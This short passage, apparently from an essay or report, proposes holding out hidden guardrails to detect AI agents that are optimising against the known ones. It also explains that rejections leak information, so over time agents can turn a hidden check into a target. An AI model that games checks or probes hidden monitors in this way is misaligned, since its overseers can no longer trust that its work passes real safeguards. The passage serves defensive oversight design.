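A company could test for the problem by keeping one or two guardrails out of the agents' score and records, and checking them only for changes that are about to launch. If the known guardrails stay flat while the hidden ones fall, optimisation is probably making the known ones less reliable. The company should also avoid telling the agents why a change failed a hidden check. Even a rejection without a reason gives them some information, so after enough rejections a hidden guardrail becomes another target, and the company will need a new one.
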